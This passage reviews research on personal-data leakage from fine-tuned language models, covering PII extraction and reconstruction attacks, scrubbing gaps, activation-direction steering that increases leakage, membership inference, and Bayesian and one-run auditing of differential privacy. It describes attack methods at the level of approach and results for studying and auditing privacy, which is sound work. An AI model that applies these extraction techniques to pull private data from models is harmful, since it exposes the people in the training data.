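Larger models mostly leaked more. On the court cases, extraction recall rose from 9% for the smallest model to 13% and 23% for the next two sizes, while with DP it stayed at about 3% for all three. Reconstruction, however, succeeded for 18.3% of names with GPT-2 Large but only 13.1% with GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size. On the emails and reviews, XL leaked the most.

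The paper's abstract claims attacks that extract up to ten times more PII than existing ones. That figure comes from reconstructing names in the Enron emails with GPT-2 Medium, where the existing TAB attack recovered 0.67% of names and the new attack recovered 7.26%. Emails suit the new attack because the recipient's name usually comes at the start, with almost no text before it. The improvement was about threefold on the court cases, and with the smallest model on the Yelp reviews the rate only rose from 0.33% to 0.42%. The attack was weak at suggesting candidate names. When the right name was among the candidates for the emails, the attack ranked it first about 70% of the time, so an attacker with a staff directory would do far better than 7%.

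### What scrubbing misses

The zeros in the scrubbing column mean only that no names the tagging tools could recognise were leaked, because the same tools were used to mask names and to count leaks. If the tools missed an unusual name, it stayed in the training text, where the model could learn it, and any leak of it went uncounted. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results a lower bound. They cite tests in which a tagger fine-tuned on human annotations found 84% to 93% of the PII, and one without such training found 77%.

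More recently, *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) confirmed the problem for one of the same tools, Microsoft's open-source Presidio. When used to scrub medical and legal conversations, Presidio easily detected email addresses, but it left nearly half of the place names unmasked and masked some medication doses because they looked like dates of birth.

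Scrubbing also made the model less useful, though perplexity barely reflected this, rising only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data. When a task needed personal details, such as editing a patient's email to a doctor, the scrubbed model left placeholders in 36% of its medical replies and 15% of its legal ones, even though the prompt contained the details.

### Memory or a good guess?

A correct name or address is evidence of leakage only if the model could not have guessed it from the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most reported leaks fail this test. They studied public models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. They scored how much of the target information each prompt already contained, based on the longest run of characters the two shared.

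Given the 100 tokens before an email address in its training data, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the addresses. The overlap between the preceding text and the address averaged 90% for the addresses it completed and 50% for those it didn't. When the overlap was below 50%, the model completed almost no addresses. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the preceding text contained equally strong cues, the model completed addresses that were not in its training data about as often.

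Lukas and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They give the example of an email that greets a masked person and then mentions the homepage johndoe.com, and they removed every case that the public GPT-2 got right. They also masked the other PII that the tagger found in each sentence, including email and web addresses. Their extraction attack used an empty prompt, so cues can hardly explain its 23% recall on the court cases.

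Their control is weaker against patterns that a model learns during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on enough court cases can learn that applicants in cases against Turkey usually have Turkish names, and it would then do better than a random pick without having memorized any applicant's name. Some of the 8% under DP may be guesswork of this kind, as may some of the leaked Enron email addresses. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models.

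*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of memorisation in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on data containing the same 50 canaries, each an email address or phone number, and varied only the number of copies. When prompted with the words before each canary, the model produced none of the canaries with one copy of each in the data, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty. The prompts were the same each time, so cues in them cannot explain the rise.

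Public models can also produce real email addresses from prompts that name nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-J-6B received a blank email header 5,000 times and returned 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron emails it was trained on.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked much larger models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, excluding anyone whose address followed an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, surname. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right address for 15.5% of them. After further training on factual questions that contained no personal data, it gave the right address for 37%. A company could therefore make an existing leak worse by training on data with nothing private in it. To check for guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked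 for invented addresses, which the models never produced. However, those addresses contained arbitrary numbers, so the check would not detect a model that guessed real addresses from a less common naming rule.

### Newer models

The Enron emails are a poor test of what a newer model learns in fine-tuning, because its developer may already have included them in the original training data. Furukawa and Oprea avoided this problem by adding invented personal details to the medical and legal conversations and comparing each model before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the success rates on the medical data for an attacker who knows only a person's name and has 50 guesses:

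| | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Gemini-2.5-Flash before | Gemini-2.5-Flash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.19% | – | – |

The increases for email addresses and cities are modest, given that the attacker has 50 guesses. Part of the increase for email addresses may come from learning how the invented addresses were formed from names. A name gives no such help with a date of birth, and the attack achieved almost nothing on dates of birth. Fifty random guesses among the roughly 25,000 dates in seventy years would be right about 0.2% of the time.

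The effect of fine-tuning still depended on the model's size. For an attacker with five guesses and a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the recovery rate for email addresses by 13.8 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points in the 7-billion one, but did not raise it in a 3-billion one.

Noor and colleagues found that leakage rose much more steeply with repetition than in GPT-2, where it rose proportionally. Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16% of the canaries that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B revealed only 8% of those that appeared twenty times. The difference from GPT-2 may come from the attack, since Noor and colleagues prompted with the exact words before each canary, while Lukas and colleagues counted names in freely generated text.

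The two papers also differ on whether membership inference helps predict which training text can be extracted. Lukas and colleagues found that sentences with high membership scores were usually easier to reconstruct. In Noor and colleagues' tests, the window-based membership attack of Chen and colleagues was little better than chance (AUC 0.54) at predicting which canaries would be extracted. A model owner who tests only for membership inference could therefore miss the secrets most at risk of extraction.

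With DP at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the canaries in 9,600 attempts, even those with fifty copies, for which the formal guarantee is only ε = 250. But DP also reduced Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers.

Better attacks can also reveal leaks that plain sampling misses. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Enron emails and extracted 7,944 real addresses by plain sampling. They extracted 11,140 with prompts from *Private Investigator*, a 2025 method by Keum and colleagues that searches for wording likely to elicit personal information.

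Their own method works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found directions in the activations linked to PII. Adding such a direction increased the leakage in most tests and often extracted items that other attacks had missed. In tests on the smallest model, subtracting it reduced the leakage, usually without making the text worse. This defence needs no retraining, but the information stays in the weights, so it offers little protection once an attacker has a copy of the model.

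Marchyok and colleagues also trained the smallest model with DP at ε = 8. With plain sampling, they then extracted about 96% fewer email addresses, but only 16% fewer names on one email collection and 67% fewer on the other. Names recur across many messages, and Lukas and colleagues expected DP to be weakest in such cases. Common names are also easy to produce by chance, so some of the remaining matches may not be leaks.

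## How well does differentially private training protect in practice?

At ε = 8, the general formula allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.999, but when Lukas and colleagues trained a model at that level, their membership attack did no better than random guessing. Part of the gap exists because the proof behind DP-SGD has to hold even for an attacker who sees every update to the weights during training and can tamper with them, while most real attackers see only the finished model.

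A company that knows only the proven ε must therefore either add a lot of noise and lose accuracy, or accept a large ε and guess how much protection is left. In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2023), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues proposed measuring the protection instead. They train many models in the same way, attack each one, and work out which values of ε fit the attacker's record of right and wrong answers.

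### From an attacker's mistakes to ε

The measurement uses a demanding membership game. The attacker knows all the other training records and must guess whether one chosen record, included or left out by a coin flip, is among them. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker answers "member" when the record is absent, and the false negative rate (FNR) is how often the attacker answers "nonmember" when it is present.

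The DP inequality limits how low the two rates can be. Consider all the models on which the attacker would answer "member". Training with the record produces one of them with probability 1 − FNR, and training without it does so with probability FPR, so DP requires 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The same reasoning for the answer "nonmember" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. Solving both for ε gives a lower bound:

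ε ≥ max { ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR], ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR] }

An attack with these error rates rules out any smaller ε. If this lower bound exceeds the ε calculated by the privacy accounting, the training code probably has a bug.

This formula can find leaks that the formula for advantage misses, because advantage depends only on the sum of the two error rates. Suppose an attacker identifies 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of nonmembers. The advantage is 0.049, which implies only that ε is at least 0.1. The new formula gives a lower bound of ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9, because the attacker is almost always right when answering "member".

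The attacker's error rates have to be estimated, which takes a lot of computation because each guess requires a newly trained model. Even if the attacker guesses correctly 2,000 times out of 2,000, the usual method shows only that ε is at least 5.6 (with 90% confidence).

### One joint estimate instead of two separate ones

In the paper's example, the record is in the training data for half of 200 trials. The attacker makes 35 false negatives and 25 false positives, so FNR is 0.35 and FPR is 0.25. With δ set to 0.05, the formula gives ln(0.60/0.25), or about 0.88. With so few trials, the true value could be well above or below that.

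The older method computes a confidence interval for each of the two error rates, then takes the smallest and largest ε allowed by any pair of rates within those intervals. In the example, this gives a 95% interval for ε of 0.295 to 1.489.

That interval for ε is wider than it needs to be. Its extremes occur only if both error rates are far from their measured values in the same direction, which is unlikely. It also covers many pairs of error rates that lie outside the two original intervals. The researchers wanted only 95% coverage. With a slightly narrower kind of interval for the error rates, the pairs inside both intervals had a total probability of 96.3%, but the resulting range for ε covered 99.8%.

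Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues work with the two rates together. They start from a weak assumption about each rate and update it with the counts, which gives one probability curve for FNR and another for FPR. The trials with the record are independent of those without it, so multiplying the curves gives the probability of every pair of rates. Each pair corresponds to one ε, the smallest that permits it. The probability that ε is below 1, for example, is the total probability of all pairs whose ε is below 1. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of the distribution of ε leaves an interval of 0.522 to 1.268, about 38% narrower than the old one from the same 200 trials.

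The new method can also reduce the number of models needed. For an attack that is right 60% of the time, estimating ε to within 0.15 takes about 1,500 models with the old method and just over 500 with the new one.

### What the measurements found

The experiments used two classifiers, both small by current standards. One was an image network with just under a million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The other was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on the SST-2 dataset to tell positive from negative film reviews. Training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy from 71% to 65% on the pictures and from 93% to 90% on the reviews.

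The attack was LiRA, a method by Carlini and colleagues. It compares the target model's loss on a record (a measure of its error) with the losses of other models that the attacker has trained with and without that record. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained 512 such models and also used them to find the most vulnerable records, which became the targets. These are the 90% intervals for ε from 1,024 trials:

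| | Older method | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, no DP | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2.2 to 4.5 |
| Pictures, ε = 8 | 0.23 to 7.7 | 1.1 to 5.0 |
| Reviews, no DP | 0 to ∞ | 4.0 to 9.2 |
| Reviews, ε = 8 | 0 to ∞ | 0.12 to 8.5 |

For the images, the paper reports a narrowing of 40% without DP and 48% with it, although the first figure comes to only 34% when calculated from the rounded endpoints.

For pictures at ε = 8, the attack's results were consistent with an ε between 1.1 and 5.0. This supports the view that the guarantee overstates the risk from a black-box attacker, but the range is wide. An ε of 1.1 would cap the attacker's advantage at 0.50, and an ε of 5.0 would cap it at 0.99. For the reviews, the interval includes the proven ε and nearly every value below it.

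Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) also compared typical records with vulnerable ones in an earlier preprint version, using a simpler attack and an image model trained at ε = 10. The interval was 0.005 to 0.17 for records picked at random and 0.15 to 6.4 for the most vulnerable records. The low average therefore does not rule out far weaker protection for a few people.

The lower ends of these intervals need careful interpretation. When δ is tiny, the method practically never returns zero, because almost any pair of error rates corresponds to some positive ε. The attack on random records was right in exactly 500 of 1,000 trials, no better than chance, yet the interval still started at 0.005. On the vulnerable records, the attacker gave the same answer in 999 of 1,000 trials and was right on the one exception, so the lower end of 0.15 rests on very little evidence. In the published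 version, the system also tries every cut-off for the attacker's confidence and keeps the one with the highest lower bound, so some of that bound may be due to luck.

Microsoft distributes the estimation code as an open-source library called Privacy Estimates. Users can replace the attack in the full system to match how they deploy their model. A company that runs its model as a cloud service can test with a black-box attack, and one that puts the model on customers' phones can use an attack that relies on the weights.

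### Many guesses from one model

Training a thousand models is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, so the preprint tested a shortcut adapted from Malek and colleagues. The experimenter uses m target records per model instead of one, flips a separate coin for each, and collects m answers. With m = 100, ten models give a thousand answers.

Answers from one model aren't independent, but the statistical method assumes they are. To measure the effect, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained 6,666 models and compared the shortcut of taking many answers from each model with the full procedure. With DP and random records, the estimates agreed almost perfectly, even when all 1,000 answers came from a single model. With DP and vulnerable pictures, they agreed at 10 and 100 records per model, but at 1,000 the interval shrank from 0.15–6.4 to 0.062–2.1, which would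 make the training look safer than the full procedure could show.

Without DP, the shortcut failed much earlier. For vulnerable pictures, the full procedure gave an interval of 3.3 to 5.2, while the shortcut with ten records per model gave 0.015 to 0.36, which would wrongly suggest that an unprotected model leaked almost nothing. The preprint presented the shortcut as a main contribution, but the published paper drops it, reporting mixed results and saying that the researchers could not identify conditions under which it works consistently.

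Later methods audit with a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the two main designs. In the original, by Steinke and colleagues (2023), the auditor prepares many canaries, includes a random selection of them in the training data, and then guesses which ones the model was trained on, but can skip doubtful cases. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2024) sort the canaries into small sets, train on one from each set, and have the auditor identify it, which gives better estimates.

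These methods make audits possible when training a model a thousand times is impractical. According to *UniAud* (2025), however, they lose some power to detect leakage, especially as the number of canaries in the run grows, again partly because the results depend on one another. A low estimate from one run is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same estimate from a thousand. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) are among the attempts to get tighter estimates from a single run.

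Even one special training run is impractical if the model is already on the market. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes to audit such a model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. The two groups may differ in date or source, which can distort the estimate, as in the example of the two hospitals. The method corrects for this distortion.

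### The attacks nobody tried

Each of these estimates describes one attack on the chosen records. A better attack, or an attack on a more exposed record, may reveal more, so the risk may exceed even the upper end of an interval. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues acknowledge this and define their estimate relative to a particular kind of attacker. A company that treats that estimate as the true ε of its training will be too confident in its privacy protection.

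*MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this doubt by adding a second unknown besides ε, the strength s of the attacks, which runs from 0 to 1. The 2023 method implicitly assumes s = 1, meaning that every attack is as good as the privacy guarantee allows. At lower values, the attacks may fall short of that limit. The 2025 method estimates ε and s together from the error counts of several attacks or several target records, so it can still use an attack's results when a better attack exists.

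This is more cautious, but a failed attack may still mean either good protection or a poor attacker, and the error counts from one attack don't show which. With little data, the answer will depend heavily on what the auditor assumed about s at the start.

The other remedy is to find better attacks. In November 2022, Microsoft launched a public contest to find them, the Microsoft Membership Inference Competition (MICO) (Microsoft, 2022). Salem, Cherubin, Zanella-Béguelin and Paverd organised it with Ana-Maria Cretu of Imperial College London. They trained 2,400 models on pictures, film reviews and shopping records, some without DP and others at ε = 10 or ε = 4. Entrants received the full weights and had to say which of 200 records per model were in the training data. Their score was the share of members they identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of nonmembers.

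The contest drew 509 entries from 58 participants, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition*. Models trained at ε = 4 were the hardest to attack, and those trained without DP were the easiest. One anonymous participant won all four tracks with a version of LiRA. Although all participants had the models' weights, the winning attacks used only the output probabilities. In one track, the organisers also revealed all the other training records, but the winner did not use them. Microsoft concluded that attacks still had much room to improve. If so, estimates based on LiRA probably understate what an attacker with the weights could do.

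### Proving a limit for a particular attack

A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The closed-form bounds of Cherubin and colleagues, which limit membership and attribute inference without going through ε, are of this kind. Three settings of DP-SGD matter for membership inference: the share p of the dataset in each batch, the number of steps T, and the amount of noise σ relative to the limit on gradients. The bound is

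advantage ≤ erf( p√T / (√2 · σ) ) + an approximation error

where erf is the error function from statistics. For small values, the right-hand side is roughly 0.8 × p√T/σ, so doubling the noise halves the attacker's advantage, while training four times as long doubles it. With 5,000 steps and σ = 1, a company that wants to hold the attacker to 51% right answers can include about 0.035% of its data in each batch.

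The proof considers an attacker who sees, at each step, random noise plus the target's gradient whenever the target is in the batch. Cherubin and colleagues replace this occasional contribution with its average, p times the gradient at every step. The attacker then has to tell two bell curves apart, a problem with an exact formula. This replacement causes the approximation error. Compared with a precise but much slower accounting program, the bound was off by at most 0.01 for σ of 1 or more and up to 50 passes through the data. The bound becomes unreliable below σ = 1, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it there.

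Some of the gap between theory and practice comes from calculating the limit on membership advantage through ε rather than directly. For a model trained on a set of US census records with ε of about 0.5, the direct calculation gives a limit of roughly 0.1, while the general formula gives 0.24. Many practitioners would consider that ε extremely safe, but an advantage of 0.1 isn't negligible. It still allows an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of nonmembers to identify 20% of members.

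The limits for attribute inference were lower than those for membership inference. On shopping records, the best model's membership advantage was at most 0.13, while the advantage at guessing whether a customer had bought a certain product was at most 0.01. On census data, the corresponding limits were 0.12 for membership and 0.07 for age. Besides the training settings, the attribute limit depends on how much each record's gradient would change if the sensitive value were different, which the training software has to measure. The resulting figure depends on the private data and can reveal who is in the dataset, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping it secret when membership is also sensitive.

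### When only generated text is released

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private text, have it write new text of the same kind, and publish only the new text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested what the published text reveals about the private text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on film reviews and on news articles, without DP. Each training set contained about half of a set of 1,000 canaries, usually with 12 or 16 copies of each. The model then wrote as many texts as the original dataset contained.

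The attacker sees only those texts. The best attack counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in them and uses the counts to score a canary. It then compares this score with scores from four reference datasets, which the attacker generates using models trained with and without the canary. This requires more knowledge than a real attacker would usually have, but it is acceptable in a worst-case audit.

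| AUC with 12 copies of each canary | Attack on the model | Attack on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary canaries | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews, odd canaries | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| News, ordinary canaries | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| News, odd canaries | 0.996 | 0.65 |

Publishing only the text therefore reduces leakage considerably but does not keep membership secret. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary needs 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as exposed through the text as through the model. In a count for film reviews, about five of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the text on average, but about four appeared even when the model had not been trained on that canary. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared. The attack instead detected canaries through a slight shift in which words appeared side by side, so it reveals that a record was in the data but not what the record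 said.

Odd canaries, like the rare-word phrases that were easiest to recover in the 2020 experiments, are the standard choice for testing a model, but they work poorly for testing the text it generates. A model memorizes stranger canaries better, but it is unlikely to produce anything like them when asked for an ordinary film review. With the strangest canaries, the attack on the generated text did no better than guessing. An auditor who used them could certify a generated dataset as safe even though it leaks information about more ordinary records.

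Meeus and colleagues suggest canaries that begin like a real record and end strangely. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to begin its output the same way, and the strange ending is easier to memorise. On film reviews, with 16 copies of each canary, this raised the AUC from 0.67 for fully artificial canaries to 0.76, compared with 0.74 for real reviews. On news, the best result was 0.72, up from 0.69. The gain disappeared when the attacker could wrongly flag only 1% of nonmembers. At that limit, the best canaries were real reviews for the film data and fully artificial text for news. Even with those, the attack identified only about one member in ten.
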